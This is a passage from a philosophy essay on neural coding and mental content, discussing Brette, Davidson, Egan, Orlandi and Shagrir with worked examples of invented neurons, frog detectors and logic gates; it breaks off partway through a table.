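In *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?*, Brette (2018) uses this dependence on the experimenter to argue that talk of neural codes is often misleading. His first objection is that the supposed code depends on details of the experiment that aren't present in the neuron's activity. Suppose a neuron fires 20 spikes for a bright vertical bar, 12 for a bright tilted bar, 12 for a dim vertical bar and 4 for a dim tilted one. Then 12 spikes mean "tilted" in an experiment that uses only bright bars, and "vertical" in one that uses only dim bars. The experimenter knows which experiment is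 running, but the 12 spikes don't carry that information. "This neuron codes for tilt" is therefore a claim about the neuron together with the experimental set-up.

This supports the first premise more generally than the other cases do, because any experiment has to hold some things constant. It weakens labels for single neurons the most. If a second neuron responds only to brightness, a researcher can tell from both neurons' responses whether the bar is tilted, but not from the first neuron's response alone.

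Brette's second objection would apply to both neurons together. He argues that codes carry information only by reference to things whose meaning is already known. An experimenter who has shown the animal many bars can look up which bar goes with 12 spikes, but the animal cannot. It has to build up information from the relations between its sensations and actions. In *Neural coding* (2019), his reply to commentators, Brette adds that an encoding needs a reader, and that we would then have to explain how the reading produces content. A similar regress arises if every label needs an observer whose own thoughts need labels. Brette instead understands representation in terms of processes with certain properties. So he rejects neural codes as an account of representation, which is different from saying that no fact settles what an animal represents.

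Brette's third objection is that a code suggests a causal chain from a stimulus to an encoder to a decoder, whereas spikes are events in a system whose parts all affect one another. Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, reply mainly to this objection and to his related claim that only a whole organism has functions, not the parts of its brain. They answer that biologists routinely assign functions to parts, such as the heart's function of circulating blood, even if the goals those functions serve belong to the organism. They also argue that a circular system can contain simple encoding relations between pairs of its parts.

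Brette complains that codes take no account of the animal's goals, and Barack and Jaegle reply that researchers can define encoding in terms of variables that matter to the organism's biological fitness. If they are right, an animal's needs give researchers a reason to include some variables rather than others, which would count against the second premise. Sometimes more than one candidate would remain, since both flies and food matter to a frog. Barack and Jaegle don't claim otherwise, and they accept that the contents of the messages "still need to be determined".

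## When a change of variables changes only the description

If an animal's needs favour some variables over others, as Barack and Jaegle suggest, then a researcher's list can be right or wrong. A simpler realist reply treats a list of variables as a set of coordinates, so it doesn't need any list to be right. On a map whose axes run east and north, a hilltop might lie 3 kilometres east and 4 kilometres north of a town. If the axes are turned about the town until one passes through the hilltop, the hilltop lies 5 kilometres along that axis and 0 along the other. The hill hasn't moved, and there is still a fact about where it is. According to the realist, exchanging one list of variables for another likewise changes only the description of what a neuron represents.

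The hilltop comparison closely fits the first of the two invented neurons. One researcher described that neuron using the options' separate values, x and y, and a colleague used the average of those values, a, and half the difference between them, d. If x and y are the axes of a graph, a and d are axes at 45 degrees to them. "Mixed" and "pure" describe how the neuron lines up with the chosen axes, much as "partly east and partly north" describes how the hilltop lines up with east and north.

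### What stays the same in the two neurons

The realist can use information theory to check what the exchange preserves. It measures in bits how much a signal reduces uncertainty, where one bit halves the number of equally likely possibilities. Suppose the neurons have no noise and the four conditions are equally likely, so the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If the first neuron fires at 18 (both options good) or 2 (both bad), only one possibility remains, so the observer gains 2 bits. If it fires at 10, two remain, so the observer gains 1 bit. Each case occurs on half the trials, so the neuron carries 1.5 bits on average. The second neuron fires at 14 when the options have the same value and at 6 when they differ. Either rate leaves two possibilities, so this neuron carries 1 bit.

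These figures are the same whatever the researchers call the variables. Each pair of values for x and y corresponds to exactly one pair for a and d, and the calculation uses only the probabilities of the conditions and the rates that go with them. Each neuron also groups the conditions in the same way as before. The first sorts them into three groups (both good, one good, neither good), and the second into two (same and different).

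However, researchers usually label a neuron with a variable rather than a grouping of conditions, and the amount of information the neuron carries about a variable depends on which variable they pick. Someone who knows that the left option is good still can't tell whether the first neuron will fire at 18 or at 10. That leaves 1 of the neuron's 1.5 bits unexplained, so it carries only 0.5 bits about x. Someone who knows the average can predict the rate exactly, so the neuron carries all 1.5 bits about the average.

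| Variable | First neuron (bits) | Second neuron (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the four conditions holds | 1.5 | 1 |
| Value of the left option, x | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value of the right option, y | 0.5 | 0 |
| Same or different | 1 | 1 |
| Average value, a | 1.5 | 1 |
| Half the difference, d | 1 | 1 |

So the variable a neuron carries the most information about depends on which variables are on the list. If the list has only x and y, they tie for the first neuron's label. If the researcher adds "same or different", that becomes the label, with 1 bit. If the colleague then adds the average, the label changes again, because the neuron carries more information about the average.

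The label also depends on how researchers measure selectivity. A regression would not have led them to label the first neuron "same or different", because its rate averages 10 in both cases. But a rate of exactly 10 shows that the options differ, and any other rate shows that they match. For a similar reason, the neuron carries 1 bit about d even though the regression on a and d gave d a weight of zero.

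A realist could try to restore a single answer by always choosing the variable that matches the firing rate exactly, which is the average for the first neuron. This choice doesn't depend on anyone's list, but in any noiseless experiment, grouping the conditions by firing rate defines such a variable for every neuron. The variable only redescribes how the neuron responded, so by this standard the neuron's response could never be wrong.

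The figures also assume a fixed set of conditions with fixed frequencies. If the options had equal values on eight trials in ten, the second neuron would carry about 0.72 bits instead of 1. The comparison with coordinates doesn't cover this kind of change, because the situation itself would be different.

### Scales for temperature and for belief

Philosophers know this reply best as an analogy with measurement. Water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit, but its freezing point is not indeterminate, because a rule (multiply by 1.8 and add 32) turns every Celsius reading into the Fahrenheit reading for the same temperature. The rule preserves only some relations between the numbers. On the Celsius scale 20 is twice 10, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 15, and it is still twice as large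 in Fahrenheit, where the rises are 18 and 9 degrees. The labels "pure" and "mixed" depend on the choice of variables, as the first comparison depends on the scale, while the grouping of the four conditions stays the same, as the second comparison does.

In *A Defense of Derangement*, Pietroski (1994) uses temperature to argue against an inference much like the one from relative labels to indeterminate content. There can be a fact about what the temperature is even though no fact makes one scale the correct one, because different scales can all describe the same temperature correctly. Pietroski was answering an argument that other philosophers had connected with Donald Davidson's work. The argument was that there are no languages, because no fact settles which theory of meaning is correct for a speaker.

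Davidson himself applied the analogy to belief. When we report what someone believes, we use a sentence of our own to keep track of their state of mind, as we use numbers to keep track of weights. Different sentences may do this equally well, but he did not think this made the state of mind vague or unreal. Pietroski quotes his example about preferences, in which the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three alternatives, and −17, −2 and 13 do so equally well. Multiplying the first set by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second, so the steps between the alternatives remain equal.

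In *Measurement‐Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes*, Robert Matthews traces the idea to the late 1970s and early 1980s and names Davidson and Dennett among the philosophers who began it. He had already developed his own version in *The measure of mind* (2007). On his account, "Jones believes that interest rates will fall" works like "Jones weighs 150 pounds". Each sentence identifies a state of Jones by relating him to something abstract, a proposition in the first case and a number in the second. Matthews thinks we have no more reason to expect a sentence about interest rates in Jones's head than to expect the number 150 inside him.

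Davidson used the analogy to show that a thought can be real although several sentences describe it equally well, whereas Egan uses it to show that content is part of our way of describing the system. In her book *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025), she argues that an object at 20 degrees Celsius doesn't have a numerical property. Similarly, someone who believes that it is raining need not stand in any substantive relation to something that means *it is raining*. The person has a "causal complex", something in them that helps to produce their behaviour, and we pick it out with the words "that it is raining". Egan treats neural states the same way in her Brains Blog precis of the book, where she holds that they have accuracy conditions only relative to a description that serves someone's purposes.

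Davidson and Egan agree that something real stays the same when the description changes, but this helps a realist about content only if content is part of what stays the same. Content might be like the temperature, which is the same whatever scale we use, or like the number 20, which depends on the scale. In the second case, only the physical state and its causes and effects stay the same under a new label. The analogy fits both views equally well, so it can't show which is right.

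### Is choosing a content like choosing a scale?

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, objects that choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit seems more arbitrary than choosing which belief to ascribe to someone. It is unclear what a different scale for beliefs would be. It would also be strange if "she believes that it is raining" picked out whatever makes her laugh uncontrollably. A realist can explain why it instead picks out what makes her behave appropriately for rain: she has a state that represents the rain.

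The laughter example does little to weaken Egan's view. Temperature readings aren't arbitrary either once someone has chosen a scale, and a room at 20 degrees Celsius is not at 30. Ascribing the wrong belief could be like reading the wrong number. Orlandi's question about what a second scale would be is harder to answer, because a new scale has to change all the readings together, by a rule.

Piers Rawling raised a similar difficulty for Davidson in 2006. Multiplying by three converts any length in yards to feet, but no such procedure converts one interpretation of a person into another. A change of units also keeps the same objects in the same order of length. Rawling thinks a change of interpretation preserves only the person's dispositions to move in certain ways in certain circumstances. The beliefs change, because the belief that p on one interpretation is the belief that q on another.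 Even the number of beliefs can change. One interpreter might take a hand movement as a signal and another as a scratch, and the first has to attribute more beliefs and intentions to explain it. Rawling concludes that if Davidson were right about how indeterminate interpretation is, there would be no beliefs for the sentences to measure. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* (1995) reaches the opposite conclusion, that indeterminacy of reference and indeterminacy of truth both have counterparts in measurement.

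Rawling's objection does not apply to the two invented neurons. The equations x = a + d and y = a − d are as strict a rule as the one for converting temperatures, and the conversion does not change how each neuron groups the conditions. Davidson's temperature analogy therefore fits these labels better than it fits the beliefs he applied it to.

A relabelling can look like a change of scale without being one. An aneroid barometer, which Orlandi mentions for another purpose, responds to air pressure but can serve as an altimeter if its dial is marked differently. Changing the markings from hectopascals to inches of mercury changes only the units. Changing them to metres above sea level changes the quantity the dial shows, although the difference may not be apparent while the weather is steady and each pressure corresponds to one height. If the weather changes and the pressure drops by 10 hectopascals,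 the altimeter will read about 80 metres too high, while the barometer will still be right. Exchanging two labels therefore changes more than the description if a state can be accurate under one and wrong under the other in the same situation.

### Four kinds of rival labels

By this test, the coordinate reply covers some disputes about labels and not others.

| Rival labels | Example | Could the state be accurate under one and not the other? | What would decide between them |
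|---|---|---|---|
| Intertranslatable | "Both options are good" and "the average is +1" | No | There is nothing to decide |
| Confounded in one experiment | Left value and right value, when the two are always equal | Yes | An experiment that varies them separately |
| Separable by the state's responses but perhaps not by its function | Fly and frog food | Yes | Disputed |
| Inseparable by any experiment | Fly and undetached fly part | No | Disputed, including whether there is anything to decide |

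#### Intertranslatable labels

The researcher and the colleague have no disagreement about the first neuron once its full equations are given, but their short labels may still differ in content. "Left value" and "average value" are not equivalent, because when the left option is good and the right one is bad, the left value is +1 and the average value is 0.

Two labels may be compatible without being translations of each other, because one is less detailed. Brons (2019), in *Patterns, Noise, and Beliefs*, imagines that Hanako believes John drives a green Toyota. "John drives a Toyota" may describe the same belief in less detail. Brons concludes that reports of beliefs describe their content without specifying it exactly. If labels for neurons work this way, "value" and "average value of the two options" need not conflict. But Brons doesn't accept every description of a belief, since some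 are misleading or false in some contexts. It can also be unclear whether a less detailed report, such as "John drives a car", describes the same belief or a different one.

#### Labels confounded in one experiment

If the two options always had the same value, the first neuron would carry exactly 1 bit about each of x, y and a. A realist who then took the three variables for three coordinates of one content would be making the altimeter mistake, because the figures match only while half the conditions are missing. "Direction" and "force" in the motor cortex can be confounded in the same way. Better experiments can at least settle what the neuron follows in such cases.

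#### Fly and frog food

An experimenter can easily separate being a fly from being frog food by offering the frog an edible beetle. Suppose that a fly, a beetle, a dark pellet and a large leaf drift past equally often, and that the frog's state occurs for all of them except the leaf. The state then carries roughly 0.81 bits of information about whether the thing is small, dark and moving, 0.31 bits about whether it is food, and 0.12 bits about whether it is a fly.

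The calculation was bound to favour Neander's answer, "small dark moving thing", because the state occurs exactly when something small, dark and moving passes, so under that label no occurrence in this experiment counts as a mistake. Someone who thinks the frog is wrong about the pellet can accept all three figures, since they measure only what sets the state off. The state's function may rule out the pellet, but it doesn't obviously settle whether the content is "fly" or "frog food".

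In a reply to a reader of her precis, Egan says that the choice of label depends on what the theorist wants to explain. "Fly" suits an explanation of the frog's role in its environmental niche, "food" an explanation of how the process helps the frog survive, and "small dark moving thing" an explanation of how the mechanism works. According to Orlandi, Egan takes the same view of toads, with "nutritious flying object" the better label for explaining how the toad's visual system evolved and "moving wormlike stimuli" for explaining how it works now.

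Orlandi replies that our inability to specify exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. Orlandi thinks the way the mechanism operates, together with its system and environment, makes some contents more plausible than others. This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from a list of candidates alone that our interests must determine which is correct. But it doesn't show that the facts narrow the list to one, and Orlandi doesn't say which content the toad's neurons have. The coordinate reply can't help here, because the two labels classify the beetle differently.

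#### Fly and undetached fly part

Wherever there is a fly there are undetached fly parts, so no stimulus could set off a detector of one without the other. On Quine's view, counting wouldn't separate the two readings either, even though two flies have many more than two parts. An interpreter who reads "fly" as "fly part" could also read "the same" as "part of the same fly". All the parts of one fly would then count as one, and two flies would still count as two.

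Davidson thought rival interpretations like these were no more worrying than two scales of temperature. In one of his examples, an interpreter takes "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to apply to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is then true in the same circumstances as before. Unlike the interpretations that worry Rawling, the standard and shifted interpretations have a strict conversion rule, since every reference shifts by the same distance.

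The coordinate reply covers this case if a state's content consists only of the conditions under which the state is accurate. "Fly" and "undetached fly part" then describe the same content, and nothing about it is indeterminate. But a fly is not one of its own parts, and a realist may think that a state's content includes which of the two it is about. On that view the labels name different contents, and the realist has to find something about the frog that favours one of them, even though both would be accurate on exactly the same occasions.

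## Egan's view that cognitive content is a gloss

Egan thinks scientists choose between contents such as "fly" and "frog food" to suit what they want to explain, and she doesn't expect anyone to find a fact about the frog that favours one over the other. She thinks scientists could explain how the frog catches its prey without giving its inner states any content about flies. On her view, the inner states and their causes and effects are real, but their content about the outside world belongs to a gloss, an informal description that accompanies a theory without being part of it.

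### From an adding machine to the eye

Egan's account starts with an adding machine. Suppose the machine stores numbers as voltages. Voltages fluctuate slightly, so an engineer counts anything from 1.5 to 2.5 volts as one state, anything from 2.5 to 3.5 as the next, and so on. Egan calls this grouping the realisation function. It picks out the vehicles and ignores differences that don't matter to how the machine works. A second mapping, the interpretation function, assigns 2 to the first of these states, 3 to the next, and so on. The machine computes addition if the states for any two numbers always cause it to enter the state for their sum.

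Egan is a realist about the vehicles. She compares them to genes, which molecular biologists pick out by grouping chemical structures according to their power to produce proteins. She calls the numbers mathematical content, meaning the arguments and values of the function that a mechanism computes. Content about things in the world, such as an edge or a fly, is cognitive content. The adder has only mathematical content, but her main scientific example has both kinds.

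That example comes from the theory of vision that David Marr published in 1982. Marr described a filter early in the visual system that takes the brightness at each point of the retinal image and computes a function called the Laplacian of a Gaussian. The Gaussian part blurs the image by averaging each point with its neighbours, which removes noise. The Laplacian part measures how the rate of change in brightness itself changes from place to place. A single row of points shows the idea:

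| Step | Values along the row |
|---|---|
| Brightness after blurring | 10, 10, 10, 20, 40, 50, 50, 50 |
| Change from each point to the next | 0, 0, 10, 20, 10, 0, 0 |
| Change in that change | 0, 10, 10, −10, −10, 0 |

The bottom row switches from positive to negative where the brightness rises fastest, between 20 and 40. Such a switch is called a zero-crossing, and Marr's model uses zero-crossings to detect edges.

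Egan (2013), in *How to think about mental content*, points out that the filter would compute the same function in a world where light behaved differently, or as part of an auditory system. So the calculation alone can't explain how anyone sees. We also need the fact that, in our surroundings, when sharp changes in brightness turn up in the same place at several degrees of blurring, something physical is usually there, such as the boundary of an object or a change in the lighting.

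### What the theory proper contains

Egan calls the part of a scientific account that suffices to explain a capacity the theory proper. Egan (2018), in *The Nature and Function of Content in Computational Models*, lists five components:

1. the mathematical function that the mechanism computes, such as the Laplacian of a Gaussian;
2. the algorithms, or step-by-step procedures, for computing it;
3. the structures that the algorithms maintain, such as one that Marr called EDGE;
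4. the processes that operate on those structures;
5. the ecological component, which consists of facts about the normal environment, including regular links between inner states and outer properties.

The first four describe the filter in any environment. The fifth explains why computing this function helps an animal see in our environment. If EDGE regularly occurs when there is an edge in front of the animal, and later processes use EDGE to work out the layout of the scene, we can understand why the animal doesn't walk into things. We can understand this without saying that EDGE represents anything. Egan regards "EDGE represents edges" as shorthand for these facts, and notes that Marr could have named the structure "INTERNAL STRUCTURE #17" instead.

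Her other main example is Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of how people reach for objects. At one stage, the brain subtracts the hand's position from the target's. If the hand is 10 centimetres to the right of a fixed point and 5 in front of it, and a cup is 30 to the right and 25 in front, the hand must move 20 to the right and 20 forward. A sailor who knew where his ship and a buried treasure lay relative to his home port could plot a course by the same subtraction. To explain reaching, the theorist must also say how the body uses the result and where the hand and the cup are.

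On Egan's view, the theory proper is enough without content. She argues that scientists talk about content mainly because they start from a capacity they already describe in those terms, such as seeing what is where, and need to show that their mathematics explains it. A gloss connects the mathematics to that capacity. It also helps scientists keep track of what a mechanism is doing at each stage, and it can stand in for parts of a theory they haven't worked out yet.

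A gloss also lets researchers judge when the mechanism is accurate and when it makes a mistake. When a shadow in poor light sets off EDGE, the filter computes the same function as always. Its response counts as a mistake only under a gloss on which EDGE represents edges.

### The argument for a gloss

Egan's opponents hold that the states in a cognitive theory have their content essentially, and that some natural relation fixes what the content is. A state has its content essentially if it would be a different kind of state with any other content. A natural relation is one that we can describe without using notions like meaning, such as causation or evolutionary history. Her argument against them goes roughly like this:

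1. If cognitive content belonged to the theory proper, it would be essential to the states that have it, and a natural relation would fix it.
2. Cognitive content is not essential to those states.
3. No natural relation fixes it.

Therefore cognitive content belongs to a gloss.

She supports the second premise with a story about a mechanism called Visua, whose states correlate with edges on Earth. A physical duplicate of Visua is on another planet, where light behaves differently and the same states correlate with shadows. Tracking shadows helps animals there see. The two mechanisms compute the same functions by the same algorithms in the same neural hardware, so a computational theorist counts them as one mechanism. But the natural gloss is "edge" on Earth and "shadow" on the other planet.

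The story continues with an editor who wants a textbook on Visua to sell on both planets and asks its author for a new edition. The author proposes a single gloss for both planets, "edgedow", an invented word that covers edges and shadows. Sales on Earth drop because readers find the new edition harder to follow. Egan thinks "edgedow" is as scientifically respectable as "edge", and that we prefer "edge" because it helps us answer the questions we ask. She supports the third premise with this point and with the failure of existing theories to single out one content.

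The first premise looks too strong. The link between EDGE and edges isn't essential to the filter either, since it doesn't hold on the other planet, but Egan includes it in the theory proper as part of the ecological component. If the theory can include a link that might not have held, it is hard to see why it can't also include content that might have been different. The story of Visua therefore doesn't establish her conclusion by itself, and her argument depends mostly on the third premise.

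### Fly, food and the theorist's purpose

Egan thinks that the theorist's purposes determine which content to assign to the frog's state, which natural relations can't do. The best label depends on what the theorist wants to explain, because each label draws attention to a different part of the same causal process. "Fly" emphasises what normally triggers the state, and "frog food" emphasises the nutrition that follows.

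If content is a gloss, it is determinate only relative to a purpose. Suppose a frog snaps at a dark pellet. An ecologist who glosses the frog's state as "fly" will say the frog made a mistake, while a physiologist who glosses it as "small dark moving thing" will say the state was accurate. The two can still agree about everything happening inside the frog. Apart from any purpose, the question of whether the state was in error has no answer. Egan calls the search for the single correct candidate content "something of a fool's errand".

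On Egan's account, content is relative to explanatory purposes, much as the train passenger's velocity is relative to a frame of reference. Unlike frames of reference, explanatory purposes depend on people, so cognitive content is also observer-relative in Searle's sense.

A purpose may not always pick out just one content. "Flying insect" seems to suit the purpose of explaining the frog's place in the pond about as well as "fly" does. Egan does have some rules of thumb. Scientists usually prefer a distant cause, such as a cat, to a nearer one, such as a cat-shaped pattern on the retina, because the distant cause helps explain how the animal deals with its environment. They also avoid contents that are long lists of alternatives.

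Egan says that scientists choose "fly" over "undetached fly part" because they write in ordinary language, where we normally speak of whole flies. But Quine's argument was originally about language, so he would say that the scientists' word "fly" is also indeterminate between the two. The gloss would then be indeterminate too, because it is written in the same language.

### Why a variable is not yet a content

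In 2026, Egan replied directly to Mace and Roskies, who had objected in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that neuroscientists can't find vehicles without assigning content first. Experimenters look for a signal that correlates with some variable, such as a feature of the stimulus, and provisionally take that variable to be the content. They then revise their ideas about the content and the vehicle together, and may end up studying a whole population of cells instead of one. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is too important to this work to be left outside the theory.

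Egan, in *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, says that experimental variables are "objective determinants of content, not content itself". The relation between a vehicle and such a variable is an essential part of the theory. A researcher may begin by guessing that certain cells represent edges, and the guess may help her find the right cells and work out what they respond to. But its usefulness doesn't make content part of the finished theory.

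Given this distinction, different labels for a neuron don't by themselves show that its content is indeterminate. One researcher found that the first invented neuron varied with the values of the left and right options, and a colleague found that it varied with their average. On Egan's account, both have reported how the neuron relates to the options, but not what it represents. Changing the list of variables changes which relations a researcher reports. To get from those relations to a content, we also need either a purpose, as Egan thinks, or a further natural fact, as realists think.

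Realists can accept everything in this reply except the claim that purposes are needed. Egan says her disagreement with them is over whether the objective facts fully determine content. She also says she treats content as a gloss because of the role purposes play, which confirms that her third premise matters most.

A reader of Egan's precis of her book objected that purposes seem to affect the theory as well as the gloss, because which correlations are relevant already depends on what the theorist wants to explain. Egan replied that scientists describe the capacity they want to explain in terms of content, but that it doesn't follow that their explanation uses content. That seems right, but it doesn't remove purposes from the theory. Egan could add that purposes only select which facts to report and don't create them, just as a geologist's interest in iron doesn't put iron in the rock. But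 a realist could say the same about content. The frog's state might represent both a fly and a small dark moving thing, with our purposes selecting which content we mention. This would be plurality, and it would explain why scientists switch between glosses as well as Egan's view does.

### Mathematical content from 2013 to 2025

In her 2013 paper, Egan put mathematical content in the theory proper and called it essential, meaning that a mechanism that computed a different function would be a different mechanism. She was arguing partly against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that the "representations" in cognitive theories don't represent anything. She replied that they represent mathematical objects. This could give the impression that at least one kind of content doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

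By the time of her 2025 book, Egan held that content attribution is always pragmatically motivated. In the precis, she writes that there is "little point in asking" whether neural structures really represent specific vectors. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she calls mathematical content a "trivial consequence" of describing a system as computing a particular function. That description is meant to capture the system's causal organisation.

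The change is mostly one of emphasis. The 2013 paper already said that mathematical content has "a pragmatic rationale", because scientists describe mechanisms with functions they already understand. According to Orlandi, who doubts that mathematical content deserves to be called content, the book still treats it as essential to the computational description. In a passage that Chirimuuta quotes in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal*, Egan's book says that without a gloss, the causal theory still shows how an animal's activity is directed at parts of its surroundings, but this directedness doesn't provide determinate content or conditions of correctness.

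The book's claim covers people's beliefs as well as the states in computational theories, so it faces the regress that arises whenever content needs an observer. If the content of every mental state is relative to a purpose, so is the content of the theorist's purpose. Egan could reply that a theorist's purpose influences the choice of gloss causally, just as the frog's state moves its tongue. That would explain how theorists choose glosses, but there would still be no fact, independent of any purpose, about what they were trying to explain. This makes "determinate relative to a purpose" less definite than it sounds.

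### Taking something for a sphere

Mohan Matthen thinks that cognitive content explains things that the theory proper can't. In *Representationalism Defended*, his comments on the 2013 paper, he considers a picture that could show either a real sphere or a clever lighting effect. The visual system computes the same mathematical result in both cases. People who see such an object cup their hands to pick it up and expect it to roll on a slope.

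Egan would say that vision computes C and succeeds because C usually correlates with spheres. Matthen replies that this doesn't explain why people cup their hands or expect the object to roll, which they do because they take it to be a sphere. They can tell spheres from lookalikes by means other than sight, and they have learned that spheres roll, not that things which look like spheres do. Matthen thinks that if children in very different surroundings all develop these responses without much experience of spheres, we could conclude that the link between C and spheres is innate, and therefore part of the visual system rather than something a commentator added.

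Egan's general answer to arguments of this kind is that they get the order of explanation backwards. Calling a state "sphere" picks out part of what causes it and what it causes, so the content can't also explain those effects. C will lead to cupped hands whatever we call it. This is a good answer to the claim that content plays a causal role. It is a weaker answer to the suggestion that the responses help to fix the content, because expecting the object to roll fits "sphere" better than "thing that looks like a sphere". Bennett made a similar point about an animal that passes up chances to eat bark. A frog that treats flies and pellets alike gives us much less evidence for choosing one content over another.

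Matthen also published a response to the paper, accusing Egan of neglecting the environment and evolutionary history. In *Explaining Representation*, Egan agrees that theorists must study the environment to work out what a system computes and why it succeeds, but she sees no reason to include the environment in the description of the system. She adds that computational theories don't have to explain why humans have the motor system they do. That is a question about evolution, and biologists can presumably explain why some animals have compound eyes without mentioning representation.

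### Does the gloss do away with representation?

Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, argues that deflationary views of representation fail to capture scientific practice or collapse into either realism or eliminativism, the view that there are no representations. Egan's view is most open to the charge of eliminativism. In a 2007 book, Ramsey had required that a theory of representation not turn representations into "mere causal relays", states that simply pass effects along. If content appears only in the gloss, the theory proper seems to describe only such relays.

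Egan rejects the requirement. Biochemists explain life without mentioning the vital force people once believed in, and a successful explanation of representation will also seem to have lost what it set out to explain. The gloss then shows what the explanation was about. The comparison is limited, because biochemists can tell that a bacterium is alive without considering anyone's interests, while on Egan's view nobody can say what the frog's state represents without considering them. In a related complaint, Chirimuuta argues that if scientific explanations may mention only causes, the absence of content from them is no reason to think content is less real.

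William Bechtel also raises the charge about scientific practice. His example is place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular location. He argues that neuroscientists study these cells to find out what they represent. Egan replies that the real achievement is to discover what conditions the cells respond to and how they affect the rat's behaviour. Once researchers know that, she thinks, saying that a cell represents a location adds nothing of theoretical importance. Both descriptions fit what the researchers did, so this example doesn't favour either side.

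Michael Rescorla offers Bayesian models of perception as a counterexample to Egan's view. These models treat perceiving as a kind of reasoning with probabilities, and they classify perceptual states by what they represent, for instance as estimates of an object's shape. Egan answers that the models don't yet specify the internal structures that carry out this reasoning, so they have no vehicles to assign content to. A better counterexample would be a theory that specifies its structures in detail and still has to classify them by content. Some realists think neuroscience already provides one.

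### Inexact content and kinds of state

Orlandi agrees with Ramsey that our inability to specify content exactly doesn't show that it depends on our interests. Egan can reply that her argument doesn't rest only on this inability, since she also argues that each candidate content is useful for explaining something different. But usefulness is weak evidence about content. A gardener may read a thermometer as a warning of frost and a driver as a warning of ice on the road, but it still measures temperature. Egan could respond that the thermometer had a maker who settled what it was for, and the toad did not.

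Egan also accepts much of Orlandi's view that facts about a mechanism and its surroundings favour some contents over others. She says a scientist could justifiably interpret a system's states as representing share prices only if the states followed the market, which would require a causal connection with it. Both think the facts rule out most contents, but they disagree over what to conclude when several remain. Egan appeals to the theorist's purposes, while Orlandi thinks the state may still have a content that we can't specify exactly.

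Orlandi also accuses Egan of begging the question when she says that the same kind of state could have had a different content. Even if a filter in the auditory system computes the same function as Marr's visual filter, it is an open question whether their states are of the same kind. Orlandi compares this to the aneroid barometer, which can also serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge. Whether these are the same kind of instrument depends on whether we classify them by mechanism or by purpose.

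Egan concedes in her 2013 paper that a property is essential only relative to some way of classifying things. She claims that computational theorists classify mechanisms by the functions they compute. Even if she is right, a state can have a content that it might have lacked. A dentist might have become a plumber, but she really is a dentist. As Orlandi says, the fact that a state might have meant something else in another system doesn't show that it lacks genuine meaning in the toad.

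## Whether computations and the states that carry them are fixed without labels

Egan can treat content as a gloss only if there is something for it to gloss. For her, this is the mathematical function that a mechanism computes and the vehicles that take part in computing it. If researchers had to label a state before they could say which function it helps to compute, or which parts of the brain's activity belong to it, her theory proper would be observer-relative too.

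### A gate that is OR or AND

A logic gate is a small circuit whose inputs and output stand for 1 (true) or 0 (false). An OR gate gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND gate gives 1 only if both are. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir uses an example from earlier work by Ned Block and Mark Sprevak to argue that one circuit can be either gate. The circuit's output voltage is high if either input is high.

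| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading high as 1 | Reading low as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | high | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 0 |
| low | high | high | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The fourth column is the table for OR and the fifth is the table for AND.

Suppose an engineer puts this kind of gate in two robot arms, each with a pressure sensor on each side of its grip. In the first arm, pressing a sensor sends the gate a high voltage, and a high output makes the arm move, so the arm moves if anything presses either side. In the second arm, pressing a sensor sends a low voltage, and a low output makes the arm move, so the arm moves only if something presses both sides. It seems natural to explain the first arm's behaviour by saying that the gate computes OR, and the second arm's by saying that it computes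 AND.

The gate is the same in both arms, so the difference must come from outside it. Shagrir thinks it comes from content. A high voltage represents pressure in the first arm, and a low voltage represents it in the second. If content determines which function the gate computes, and content is a gloss, then the function is partly a gloss too. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, call a case indeterminate when a system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which one it actually computes.

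In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan answers that the difference between the arms is causal. Pressing a sensor produces a high voltage in one arm and a low voltage in the other. How the gate responds to each voltage is a fact about the gate itself. She says that specifying its response to every combination of voltages fully determines its computational description, without any appeal to content.

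Egan is right that we can predict when each arm will move without mentioning content. But the first three columns of the table contain no 1s or 0s, and the wiring doesn't determine how to assign them. We could let 1 stand for an unpressed sensor and for an arm that stays still. The first arm stays still only if both sensors are unpressed, so on this reading its gate computes AND. We would normally say it computes OR because we want to know why the arm moves. Egan's reply therefore supports the causal table, but the choice between OR and AND still depends on our purposes.

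This may not be much of a problem for Egan, because swapping every 1 and 0 turns one reading into the other, as a formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The same outputs also count as faults on both readings. If the gate broke and gave a high output for two low inputs, it would be wrong as an OR gate (0, 0 → 1) and wrong as an AND gate (1, 1 → 0). But in that case "OR" depends on the choice of labels, as the number 20 on a thermometer depends on the scale, and only the causal table is independent of that choice, as the temperature is. Egan claimed in 2013 that a mechanism computing a different function would be a different mechanism. That claim would have to be restated as one about causal tables.

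Shagrir notes that some philosophers already leave the assignment of 1s and 0s out of computational theories. He thinks Egan can't do the same, because mathematical content would then be a gloss, as cognitive content is. She has more recently said that all content attribution has a pragmatic rationale, which suggests that she might accept this consequence.

### A gate with three voltage ranges

In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) describes a gate that poses a bigger problem for her. Its inputs and output each fall into one of three voltage ranges: low (0–3 volts), medium (4–6) or high (7–10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

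| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Medium and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, medium | medium | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
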